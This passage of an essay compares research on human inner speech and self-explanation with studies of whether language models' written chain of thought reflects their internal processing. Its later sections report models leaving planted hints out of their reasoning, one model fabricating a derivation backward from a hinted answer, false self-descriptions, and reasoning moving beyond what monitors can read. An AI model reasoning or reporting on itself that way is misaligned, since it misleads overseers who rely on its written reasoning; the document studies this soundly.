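In silent speech, slips still tended to produce real words, but they no longer tended to involve similar sounds. "R" and "l" are similar partly because the mouth makes them in similar ways. Oppenheim and Dell therefore suggested that silent speech contains words and their sounds but little detail about how to pronounce them.

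Corley, Brocklehurst and Moat (2011), in *Error biases in inner and overt speech*, disagreed with Oppenheim and Dell. In their first experiment, people were about twice as likely to report slips between similar sounds as between dissimilar ones, whether they spoke aloud or silently. Playing noise over headphones so that speakers couldn't hear themselves made no difference. The researchers found the same pattern in two more experiments, one of which used tongue twisters from Oppenheim and Dell's research.

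Dell and Oppenheim (2012), in *Insights for speech production planning from errors in inner speech*, replied that the real question is whether the effect is as strong in silent speech as it is aloud. Oppenheim had combined the published results, including those of Corley and colleagues, and found that it was about 40% weaker in silence. In another of their experiments, people who silently mouthed the words showed the full effect. Dell and Oppenheim think people put as much pronunciation into their silent speech as they need. Someone remembering a shopping list needs very little, but an actress rehearsing a speech may care how every word will sound.

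This seems the best reading of the conflicting results. It also counts against McGinn's view that planning and silent speech are the same thing, because anyone about to say "reef" aloud needs full instructions for the mouth. McGinn could reply that inner speech corresponds to an earlier stage, when the speaker has arranged the sounds but not yet planned the movements, and the slips can't rule this out. Oppenheim and Dell warn that their finding may not apply to the inner speech Levelt described, which may be more detailed because the person is about to talk.

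### Imagined speech in the motor cortex

Researchers who want to help paralyzed people communicate have compared silent and attempted speech more directly. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, used electrodes to record from four participants' motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Three could still make sounds, though strangers couldn't understand them, and the fourth could move only his eyes.

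The participants tried to say seven short words and at other times just imagined saying them. Each word produced a similar pattern of activity in both cases, but a weaker one when imagined. A computer program correctly identified 98% of one woman's attempted words and 73% of her imagined words, compared with the 14% expected from guessing.

Kunz and colleagues also found a signal, which they call the "motor-intent" dimension, that distinguished trying to speak from imagining speaking, regardless of the word. It appeared even in the man who could move only his eyes, so it can't simply reflect mouth movements.

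Three participants then silently said whole sentences that the researchers had given them, while a program tried to transcribe the sentences in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the program got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong. Two of the participants also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and the error rate was between 26% and 54%.

Fernyhough and Borghi, in *Inner speech as language process and cognitive tool*, warn that telling people to speak silently may produce something quite unlike natural inner speech. Kunz and colleagues partly addressed this by giving people tasks that might prompt inner speech without mentioning it. One woman had to remember three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then move a joystick in those directions. Her brain activity revealed the directions while she waited, but not when she had only one arrow to remember or had to copy a line that required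 similar movements. The most likely explanation is that she was silently saying "up, right, up."

In another task, two participants counted colored shapes on a screen, and the numbers that the program picked out tended to rise as they counted. But when the researchers asked people to think about something like a favorite movie quote, the program produced mostly gibberish.

These results are good evidence that silent and attempted speech share much of the same machinery in adults. They do not show that people speak silently before they speak aloud, because the participants did one or the other. Listening to a word and reading it produced similar patterns too. For another woman, the program was right 92% of the time for words she heard and 80% of the time for words she tried to say. Since she wasn't saying anything when she listened, finding a word's pattern just before someone says it would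 not show that they had first said it silently.

The recordings also count somewhat against McGinn's claim that language is essentially independent of the larynx. More recently, Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, scanned eight people as they repeated syllables in their heads, either softly or loudly. Areas that control speech movements were more active when the inner speech was louder. Loevenbruck and Baciu also cite recordings from electrodes inside the brain in which motor planning came before the predicted sensations in both silent and spoken speech. However, adults' inner speech may involve the motor system because they have been talking for decades, so we can't infer that a baby's would.

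### How much people differ

McGinn describes inner speech as "ceaseless background chatter," even in very social people. Many people would say the same of themselves, but they may be wrong about how often it happens. Fernyhough and Borghi point out that questionnaire answers may reflect what sort of mind people think they have.

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed a method called descriptive experience sampling to reduce this problem. Participants carry a beeper that goes off at random, note what was in their mind just before the beep, and later discuss it with an interviewer. In 2008 Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt reported that a group of 30 students were speaking inwardly in only about a quarter of the moments sampled. Some students did so often and others in none of their samples, but the researchers sampled few moments from each student, so those others may have spoken inwardly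 at other times.

Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) asked whether differences in inner speech affect what people can do. From 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire, they recruited 46 who reported relatively little inner speech and 47 who reported a lot. They proposed the term "anendophasia" for not experiencing inner speech.

In one task, participants saw five words one at a time and then typed them in order. With ordinary words, those with more inner speech got an average of 4.2 right, and those with less got 3.7. Those with less inner speech also did worse at judging whether the names of two pictures rhymed, such as "drawer" and "door." But the groups did equally well at switching between adding and subtracting, and at telling apart silhouettes of cats and dogs. Nedergaard told the University of Copenhagen (2024) that some people had found other strategies, such as tapping a different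 finger for each kind of problem.

Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepted that the two groups performed differently but objected that this does not show that anyone has no inner speech at all. The objection is strong because the questionnaire used a five-point scale, and the "less inner speech" group could include anyone who averaged 3.5 or below. Someone with an average of 3.5 may still talk to themselves. The questionnaire also measures how much people tend to use inner speech, not whether they can.

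The memory results support Lind too. Nedergaard and Lupyan expected that similar-sounding words such as "bought," "caught" and "taut" might confuse people with little inner speech less than other people. The similar sounds lowered each group's score by roughly 0.7 of a word. The study was too small to detect a modest difference between the groups, but those who reported little inner speech seem to have used the sounds of the words too.

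Using the sounds of words differs from experiencing an inner voice, however. *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, a commentary on both papers, argues that anendophasia concerns what people experience. If so, a memory test can't determine whether somebody has it, and researchers need careful descriptions of what people experience at particular moments.

### Fluent speakers who notice no inner speech

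If some people have never spoken inwardly yet talk normally, inner speech can't be necessary for learning to talk. It might still help most children, but McGinn could no longer call it *the* mechanism by which outer speech develops.

Nobody has shown that Nedergaard and Lupyan's participants are such people. They were adults describing their present habits. Someone who rarely uses inner speech at forty may have often named things silently at age one, and wouldn't remember it. Researchers could ask parents for any records of when the participants said their first words. If those with little inner speech started talking as early as the others, that would be modest evidence against enablement, provided the difference in inner speech goes back to infancy.

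McGinn could also say that these people have inner speech without noticing it. If planning a word counts as inner speech, they must have it, since they retrieve words and sounds like everybody else. But then the claim that inner speech comes first is almost trivial, since even Vygotsky could accept that a child retrieves a word just before saying it. To disagree with Vygotsky, McGinn has to claim that there is a period in which the child says the word silently without going on to say it aloud. The planning that precedes adult speech is not evidence of such a period.

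### The order in which children learn

People don't always learn the parts of an action in the order they perform them. To serve, a tennis player tosses the ball before hitting it, but most players learn to hit a ball long before they learn the toss. Similarly, adults may choose a word before they move their mouths, but babies babble "ba" and "da" before they have any words to choose, so they start practicing the last of Levelt's stages before they can carry out the whole sequence.

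Older children don't seem to master the stages in order either. *Inner versus Overt Speech Production* (Stephan, Saalbach and Rossi, 2020) describes an earlier study in which adults and children aged 7 to 12 named pictures aloud. The children were slower to recognize the pictures and find the words, but they did not differ from adults in the later processing of sounds and pronunciation. If children perfected each stage before the next, we would expect the opposite.

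Stephan and colleagues tested 29 children aged six and seven. Unlike adults, these children showed no detectable difference in brain activity between naming a picture silently and naming it aloud. The researchers suggest that children this age are still developing the control that adults use to keep a word silent. If so, the relation between inner and outer speech changes during childhood, and how it works in adults is a poor guide to how it began. But these children had been talking for years, so the study can't show which kind of speech came first.

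## What people's spoken reasoning reveals about their thinking

If children speak silently before they speak aloud, it is tempting to conclude that people's spoken reasoning shows how they think. The argument would go like this:

1. Inner speech develops before outer speech.
2. Outer speech expresses inner speech.
3. Inner speech is the thinking that drives what people do, or at least closely tracks it.
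4. So people's spoken reasoning reveals the thinking that drives what they do.

The argument depends most on the third premise. Suppose a man turns down a job because he is afraid he would fail. He silently tells himself that the salary is too low, and then tells his wife the same thing. His spoken words match his inner speech, but neither reveals why he turned the job down.

The order in which children acquire inner and outer speech doesn't tell us what adults use either of them for. Someone who spoke silently at ten months and aloud at twelve months could still, at forty, use inner speech mostly to comment on decisions he has already made. And if Vygotsky is right that children learn to talk to themselves aloud first, inner speech could still guide everything they do as adults.

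The second premise is also doubtful, because adults usually plan their words without first saying them silently, and they can keep their inner speech to themselves. Even perfectly candid people would reveal only their inner speech, so the argument still depends on how inner speech relates to thought.

### Whether inner speech is thought

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three views of how inner speech relates to thinking. Inner speech may express thoughts that occur in some other form, it may assist thinking, or it may sometimes be thinking. A person could use inner speech in all three ways, so the views don't exclude each other.

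Wade Munroe argues that inner speech does more in mental arithmetic than express thought, which is all that people who believe in Mentalese tend to say it does. Someone doing a long sum may silently repeat "six" to avoid forgetting it. If working memory stores only the sound of the word, they later have to interpret that sound as the number six before they can carry on. The sum then depends on the silent word, even if the word is not itself a thought.

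Keith Frankish thinks some inner speech is part of thinking. A man deciding whether to go to a party with his colleagues might silently ask himself what it will be like. The question reminds him of an annoying colleague, Henry. He tells himself that Henry will probably be there, and then that he can't face it and won't go. Frankish holds that these silent sentences are critical to the decision because they break a hard question into easier ones.

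In *Conscious thinking*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers gives a more ambitious argument for a similar conclusion. He starts from the claim that a thought is conscious only if the thinker knows about it directly, without interpreting anything. If inner speech merely expressed thoughts, people would have to interpret their own silent words to find out what they were thinking, much as they interpret what others say, so the thoughts behind the words would not be conscious. Carruthers argues that people also have to interpret themselves to discover thoughts they have not put into words. So either some silent sentences are themselves conscious thoughts, or people never consciously think that something is the case. He finds the first option more reasonable.

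His test is how the sentence leads to a decision. Suppose a man silently says, "The world is getting warmer, so I must use less fuel," and decides to walk to work. If the sentence leads directly to the decision, it is his thought. If his brain first has to translate it into Mentalese, and the Mentalese version leads to the decision, the English sentence only gave him access to the thought.

In *‘What the…!’ The role of inner speech in conscious thought* (2010), Fernando Martínez-Manrique and Agustín Vicente argue that silent words draw a person's attention to a thought that exists in some other form, rather than carrying the thought themselves. They point out that inner speech often consists of fragments such as "the meeting!", which don't specify the meeting or what the person is thinking about it. They compare inner speech to a chairperson who says "no time" to a speaker. The words make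 the speaker realize that they have run out of time, but pointing at a watch would have worked just as well.

Carruthers could reply that people experience their silent words as having a meaning, so the thought might be "the meeting!" together with what it means to the person. But someone who overheard the words would get only the fragment, so a fragment spoken aloud can be a real part of a person's thinking and still tell a listener very little.

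Carruthers later moved closer to his opponents. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his work from 2009 and 2018 is listed among views that inner speech expresses judgments and beliefs distinct from it. Even his earlier view would support the third premise only in part. He accepted that people also think in images, such as when working out how to fit awkward boxes into a car. In *The involvement of language in conscious thinking*, a chapter of his 1996 book, he also doubted that people can always tell by introspection whether a silent sentence is a judgment or just an idle thought.

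Frankish's example also suggests that even the view most favorable to the third premise leaves out some of what drives people's behavior. Even if the sentence about Henry was part of the decision, something other than words brought Henry to mind and made an evening with him seem unbearable. If the man had said every silent sentence aloud, his wife would have learned how he reached his decision, but not why Henry bothered him so much.

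### Thinking aloud and explaining oneself

Psychologists need to know how far they can trust what people say about their thinking. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed that people can report what they are currently attending to, because they hold it in short-term memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can say that 7 times 45 is 315 and that they now have to add 450. They can't say how they knew that 7 times 5 is 35, because they retrieved the answer from long-term memory in one step.

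Ericsson and Simon also distinguished three things that people do when they talk about their thinking, which they expected to have different effects.

| What the speaker does | Example | Expected effect on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Says aloud what is already in words | Saying "315" in the middle of a sum | None |
| Puts something non-verbal into words | Describing a shape they are picturing | Slower, but otherwise much the same |
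| Selects, infers or explains | Giving a reason for every move in a puzzle | May change how they think |

Researchers still use this distinction. Choi and Arguello (2026) describe the simplest case as saying aloud what one would normally say silently.

Two of the studies that Ericsson and Simon reviewed illustrate the difference between thinking aloud and explaining one's thinking. In a 1973 experiment by Karpf, people had to work out which feature of a pair of letters, such as size or color, determined the right answer. The 40 people who thought aloud solved as many problems as the 20 who worked silently, but took about 50% longer. In 1962 Gagné and Smith gave people the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which they move disks between pegs. Those who had to state a reason for every move found shorter solutions, and later did better on a harder version. Having to give reasons apparently made them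 plan more, so their explanations, even if accurate, described thinking they would not otherwise have done.

In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested the theory on a much larger scale. They combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked while doing a task with people who did it silently. On average, thinking aloud made almost no difference to how well people did, but describing or explaining their thoughts improved their performance. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down.

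This is good evidence that people can usually think aloud without disrupting their thinking, but an average effect of nearly zero can hide exceptions. Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes*, found that thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on Raven's Matrices, a test in which people complete patterns of shapes. Perhaps putting the shapes into words helped them keep track of the patterns. If so, what they said was not a record of how they would have solved the problems in silence.

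The 2011 result also doesn't show that what people said was accurate or complete. Someone could do just as well at a puzzle while voicing only the less important half of their thoughts. Ericsson and Simon expected reports to have gaps. People tend to fall silent when a task becomes very demanding, which may be when a researcher would most like to hear from them. They also lose the ability to report steps they have practiced a great deal. In a 1935 study by Rees and Israel, people solved a long series of anagrams whose letters were all scrambled in the same way. When an anagram had more than one solution, they chose the one that fit the pattern but did not report noticing any pattern.

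### Causes that people did not mention

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people's reports about the causes of their behavior are often wrong as well as incomplete. They asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked whether position might have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

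In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words and were later given categories and asked to name the first example that came to mind. Learning the pair "ocean" and "moon" made students more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorizing the words doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

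Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he walked past and set one cord swinging, as if by accident. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even when he pressed them. Some people had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help anyone solve the problem. Those people all credited the twirling weight and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

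Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked what caused their own response work out a plausible cause, much as they would for a stranger, rather than recalling the cause from memory. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked women to read a job application and rate the applicant. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee during her interview. They then asked the women how each detail had affected their ratings, and asked other people who had not read the application to guess what effect such details would have.

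On how much they liked the applicant, the women's reports closely matched the outsiders' guesses (a correlation of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement) but correlated negatively with the real effects (−0.31). On how intelligent they thought she was, both the women's reports (0.94) and the outsiders' guesses (0.98) closely matched the real effects. So even an accurate report may not come from special knowledge of one's own mind.

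These correlations are less conclusive than they look, because each compares averages for only five details. If spilling coffee made half the women like the applicant more and half like her less, every woman could report her own reaction correctly and the averages would show no effect. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had used inappropriate statistics. They reanalyzed this experiment and found evidence that the women had some access to their own thinking.

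Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other problems. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Someone who says she named Tide because her mother uses it may be right about the main reason, even if the word "ocean" also influenced her a little. And the stockings on the right may really have seemed softer to a shopper, perhaps because she looked at them last. Her report would then be correct but leave out an earlier cause.

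Ericsson and Simon replied that Nisbett and Wilson had asked the wrong question. A shopper who never thought about the position of the stockings had no memory of its influence, so she could only guess when asked for a cause. They also pointed out that in Maier's experiment, everyone who described reaching the solution in several steps mentioned the hint, while the people who didn't mention it said the solution had come to them in a single step.

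*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) takes this kind of objection further, arguing that skeptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might correctly report that she felt each pair, hesitated between two and chose the last. It would be unfair to say she can't introspect just because she doesn't know what caused her choice.

This seems a fair defense of introspection, but it doesn't answer the objection to the argument from inner speech. Someone who listens to another person's reasoning usually wants to know what decided the choice. If the shopper were a manager choosing whom to promote, her staff would care a great deal about an influence she had not noticed, even if she described the rest accurately.

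### Reasons for choices that people did not make

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group of people had overlooked a cause, but not that any one shopper's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues in Sweden found a way to test individual explanations. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

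People noticed only 13% of the 354 switches at the time, and at most 26% when switches they reported afterwards are included. When they didn't notice, most people explained the choice they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the person had picked a blonde. But a few described the face the person had originally chosen, so some explanations still contained real reasons for the original choice.

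Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found something similar with jam and tea. People tasted or smelled two samples, chose one, then tried it again and explained their choice. The researchers had secretly switched the contents of the containers. People noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

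The researchers called this "choice blindness," but people who say nothing about a switch may still have noticed it. They might be too polite to accuse the experimenter of cheating, or assume they had made a mistake. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled this out, but later research makes his answer less convincing. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents spoke up about around 10% of switches at the time but reported more than half when researchers asked them afterwards. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports that people detected 18.9% of switches immediately and 60.9% in total. Some of the later reports may be hindsight, since people who are told about a trick can easily believe they had noticed it.

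In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that did not depend on what people said. Across two experiments, 64 people chose between photographs on a computer while a camera measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Their pupils widened when the computer replaced the picture they had chosen with the one they had rejected, whether or not they said anything about it. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often notice the switch but are reluctant to mention it.

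They call this evidence conclusive, which seems too strong. A person's brain could react to an unexpected picture without the person realizing that anyone had switched it. Some comparisons were also small. In the first experiment, only 11 people provided data for switches they never reported. But the pupil measurements and the later interviews together make it likely that the original experiments overestimated how often people were fooled.

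If some people notice the switch but don't mention it, the 13% figure understates how much people know about their choices, but their explanations are no better as evidence. A man who notices the switch and politely explains why he likes the face he didn't choose is still giving reasons that did not produce his choice. Whether people notice matters mainly for what researchers should do. Encouraging people to mention anything odd should help if they are reluctant to speak up, but not if they really don't notice.

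### When spoken reasoning is a good guide

People in these experiments were mostly wrong when they explained a choice after making it. There is much better evidence for the accuracy of what people say during a task, when they can report what they have in mind instead of reconstructing it later. Their reports are also more reliable when they are not answering a leading question. Ericsson and Simon note that someone who mentions a goal without prompting gives stronger evidence of having pursued it than someone who says yes when asked about it.

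Reports are also more trustworthy when the thoughts are already in words. Someone silently reciting a phone number only has to say it aloud, but someone imagining how to turn a sofa through a doorway has to translate images into words, and may leave out whatever is hard to describe.

Spoken reasoning reveals the most about thinking when a task is too long for people to do without words. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 has to hold 315 (7 × 45) in mind while working out 10 × 45, and many people do this by repeating the number. Their mistakes can show whether they used what they said. If a woman says "351" and then answers 801, she must have added 450 to the wrong number. If she still gets the right answer, 765, she didn't use the number she said. Researchers can run a similar check on a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer.

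But people often combine steps like these with judgments they understand much less well. In another experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He acted warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Most of the students who saw him act coldly found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and said these had made them like him less. In fact, his coldness had made them find those features irritating.

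An interviewer scoring a job candidate could easily make the same mistake. If she says aloud, "Four for experience and two for communication, so that's six," that is probably exactly how she got to six. But she may have given him the two because she already disliked him, and if asked why, she would probably talk about how he communicates.

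## Whether a language model's written reasoning reflects its internal processing

A language model could write out the interviewer's sum word for word. Language models are programs that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. This reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects the factors and steps that produced the answer. The written addition might be faithful even if the model wrote nothing about why it gave two points for communication.

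McGinn's essay doesn't discuss machines. Applying its account of children to language models would require showing that models learn to reason in a similar order and that this order makes their written reasoning faithful to their internal processing. The first claim is partly true, but it doesn't imply the second.

### How a model learns to reason in writing

Developers first pretrain a model by having it predict each next token in an enormous amount of text that people wrote. A training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal settings to make that token more likely. The text includes worked solutions, proofs and arguments, so the model learns how people usually continue after "First, find the third side."

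In 2022 researchers popularized a way to get more out of this training. They showed models step-by-step solutions, or simply told them to think step by step, and the models often solved harder problems. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle whose short sides are 5 and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model typically works out in writing that the third side is 13 cm, then adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

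Many developers now add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem and the training program makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes long chains of thought as a product of this training. Some developers add another stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen 3-4B, a small model, was pretrained, then trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning, and finally trained with reinforcement learning based on people's preferences.

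Training that rewards a model only for its final answer favors text that helps the model get answers right, whether or not the text describes how it got them. If the model reaches the right answer by a shortcut it didn't write down, it gets the same reward as if it had used the steps it wrote.

### How this compares with a child's learning

Pretraining resembles one part of McGinn's account, because a model learns by comparing its predictions with other people's words, as a silent baby could. But a model predicts and writes words by the same process, so it never goes through a stage of having a language but no way to express it.

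The later stages look more like Vygotsky's order. Models learn from text that people wrote for one another, then write reasoning that isn't mainly for a reader, and developers can then train them to do without some of the writing. However, a model has to compute internally to predict even its first word, long before it writes any reasoning, so hidden computation does not come last. Its internal states are long lists of numbers that need not amount to sentences in any natural language, whereas a child whose private speech goes silent supposedly ends up talking to itself in the language it used aloud.

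The chain of thought is closer to private speech than to inner speech, since anyone with access can read it. But this comparison needs care, because much of the text a model learns from is polished. A textbook proof leaves out the mathematician's false starts, so a model trained on it learns how people present their reasoning as well as how they reason.

### A model playing a child alone with blocks

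Liang, Tay and Dennis (2026), in *Private speech*, directly compared a language model's talk with children's. They told GPT-4o that it was a three- or four-year-old alone in a room with some blocks. They chose this OpenAI model because it had no special training in step-by-step reasoning. In each of eight trials, it wrote 20 short passages, with everything it had written so far in its context. The researchers removed descriptions of actions and sorted the remaining 509 remarks, such as "Ooo, blocky!", into ten categories, including plans, questions and commands to oneself.

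They then compared the share of remarks in each category with the shares in two earlier studies of three- and four-year-olds. The correlation was 0.01 with 32 children from a 2003 study, which is practically none, and 0.93 with 18 children from a 2021 study in Turkey, which is nearly perfect.

Liang and colleagues think the task explains the difference. The children in 2003 had a set goal and help in reaching it, while the Turkish children played freely, which is closer to what the model had to imagine. The two groups of children correlated at only 0.13, so GPT-4o resembled one group much more than the other children did. But the groups also came from different countries and periods, so the task may not be the whole explanation.

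The correlation of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks because it rests on ten categories, and one large category can produce a high correlation almost by itself. Nearly half of GPT-4o's remarks described the blocks or the task, and the Turkish children also made many such remarks. The researchers classed none of the model's remarks as "other," a category that held about a fifth of the remarks from 2003. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt about a child at play makes the model more likely to write what children say in stories.

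GPT-4o also had no blocks, so its remarks could not guide any building in the way Vygotsky would expect a child's remarks to. The study measured what kinds of remarks the model made, but not whether they had any effect.

In a smaller test, the researchers asked an older model to recall lists of 100 to 300 items. The model added remarks such as "as best you can," which it did not do with lists of seven items. The researchers compare this to children talking to themselves more when a task is hard. But people also write such remarks when they face a very long list, and nobody checked whether the remarks helped the model remember.

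### Why written steps can do real work

To produce a token, a language model passes numbers through a fixed stack of layers (36 in Qwen 3-4B). Each layer can use the results of the layers below it, so the steps of a calculation can build on one another, but only up to the last layer. The model can also use its internal states from earlier tokens, but each use moves the calculation up a layer, so this doesn't get around the limit. Once the model has written a token, it can take that token as input to the first layer and go through the stack again.

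Imagine a tiny model that can do only two operations in a row before it has to write something. It gets this problem: start with 3, then double the number and subtract 1, three times over. That takes six operations. If the model has to answer at once, it gets only as far as 5. If it can write, it can proceed like this:

1. It doubles 3, subtracts 1 and writes 5.
2. It reads the 5, doubles it, subtracts 1 and writes 9.
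3. It reads the 9, doubles it, subtracts 1 and writes 17.

The written 9 is part of this calculation, just as "315" can be part of multiplying 17 by 45. A researcher can check this by changing the 9 to an 8. If the model then writes 15, it used the number in the text.

But it might still write 17, because doubling a number and subtracting 1, three times in a row, gives the same result as multiplying it by 8 and subtracting 7. A model that had learned this shortcut in training could get from 3 to 17 in two operations, and write 5 and 9 only because solutions usually include intermediate results. Every step it wrote would be correct, but the text would not show how it got the answer.

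Real models can do far more than two operations per token, but they face the same kind of limit. According to Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues' *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), the difficulty arises with problems in which each step depends on the result of the last and the number of steps isn't fixed in advance. A model can't keep computing internally until it finishes such a problem, because it has a fixed number of layers. Writing removes this limit in principle. The paper cites a proof that an idealized model can carry out any computation if it can write as many tokens as the computation has steps.

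There is some evidence that models use their written text to store intermediate results. In *Opening the Black Box*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a model component that used the earlier words "Step 4" to produce "Step 5" in a counting task. They also report that written steps help mostly with mathematics and symbolic logic, and much less with questions that mainly require knowledge. This is what we would expect if models use the text this way.

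The best reason to expect some faithfulness is that when a calculation is too long for the model's layers, whatever the model needs later has to be in the text in some form. But the model doesn't have to write down anything it won't need later. The tiny model has to write down the 9, but if it had several ways to solve the problem, it would not have to write down why it chose this one.

### Moving the steps out of the text

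Developers can train a model to stop writing steps it used to write. They begin with examples that contain every step, such as 5, 9, 17, where 17 is the answer. Once the model gets these right, they delete the 5 and train it until it can start at 9, then delete the 9 too. Yuntian Deng and colleagues taught small models long multiplication this way in 2024. Another method keeps the extra rounds of computation but feeds the model's internal state back into it instead of a written word.

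This resembles private speech going silent, and Gregory's distinction between replacing a process and doing it silently applies here too. The tiny model can't do six operations while producing one token, so it can learn to answer 17 immediately only by finding a shortcut. A larger model might have enough layers to go through 5 and 9 internally, but the answer alone wouldn't show whether it had done that or used a shortcut.

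Steps can also disappear from the text without anyone training the model to drop them. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that were better at predicting text after pretraining could reason better without writing anything down. Some changes to the models' architecture improved this unwritten reasoning too. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence for the link with pretraining and cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a model that runs its internal states through the same layers several times before writing a token. If the tiny model ran its layers twice, it could get from 3 to 9 without writing the 5.

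As models improve, they need to write out their steps for fewer problems. A test may therefore find that this year's model doesn't rely on its written steps to reach an answer, even on problems where last year's model did.

### Influences that models leave out

Barez and colleagues set out four requirements for a chain of thought to be a faithful explanation. Changing a step should affect the conclusion. The conclusion should depend on the reasoning given rather than on something else, such as a hint. The text should disclose every factor critical to the answer, though it need not describe every internal computation. Finally, the reasoning should be sound.

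The last requirement seems out of place, since an accurate record of a bad argument is still accurate. Barez and colleagues partly concede this, saying that soundness isn't strictly necessary when the model itself reasons badly. The other three are useful because researchers can test them separately. For example, the tiny model that takes the shortcut fails the first because changing the 9 makes no difference.

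A common test of the third requirement uses hints. Researchers ask a model a question with and without a remark such as "the answer is C." If the model picks C only when the remark is there, the remark influenced its answer, and the researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the remark. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's experiment with the stockings, but has the advantage that the same model can answer both versions of the question with no memory of the other, which a shopper could not do.

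In an early experiment from 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. Developers have long since replaced both models, and neither went through the reinforcement learning that later models did.

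In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason step by step. Barez and colleagues report that in those tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. So the newer training had not solved the problem, although both models are well behind current ones.

The figures don't measure how often models leave out something important in ordinary use, because the researchers planted the hints. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that tests of this kind can overstate unfaithfulness. By analogy, a student who glances at the answer key and then finds a proper proof may hand in only the proof. She has left out where she got the idea, but she may still believe the answer because of the proof.

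Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and it wrote out a derivation ending in 4. When they traced its computation, they found that the model had worked backward from the hint to an intermediate value, 0.8, that would lead to 4. The written derivation presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation. This is more serious than an omission because it would give a reader a false idea of where the number came from.

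### Explanations that a model gives afterwards

Like people, models seem to be poor at explaining afterward how they reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly through a rough lookup of what a number near 36 plus a number near 60 usually comes to. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

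Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give a more obvious example. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times and made small changes until it felt right. The model could not read aloud, so it had presumably learned this description from people's accounts of how they write poems.

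Comșa and Shanahan count a model's report about itself as introspective only if the internal state it describes helped cause the report. They think one of their examples, in which Gemini reported on its own temperature, meets this standard. Temperature is a setting developers can adjust to control how random a model's choice of words is. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote that its temperature was probably low because its recent answers had been consistent and contained few surprises. Its report was inaccurate when the temperature was high.

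The low setting affected the answers the model used as evidence, so there is a causal link. But anyone could have made the same guess from those answers, much as outsiders' guesses matched the women's reports in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment. By this definition, a model can be introspective even if it has no better access to its own workings than its readers do.

### Answers that are ready before the text reaches them

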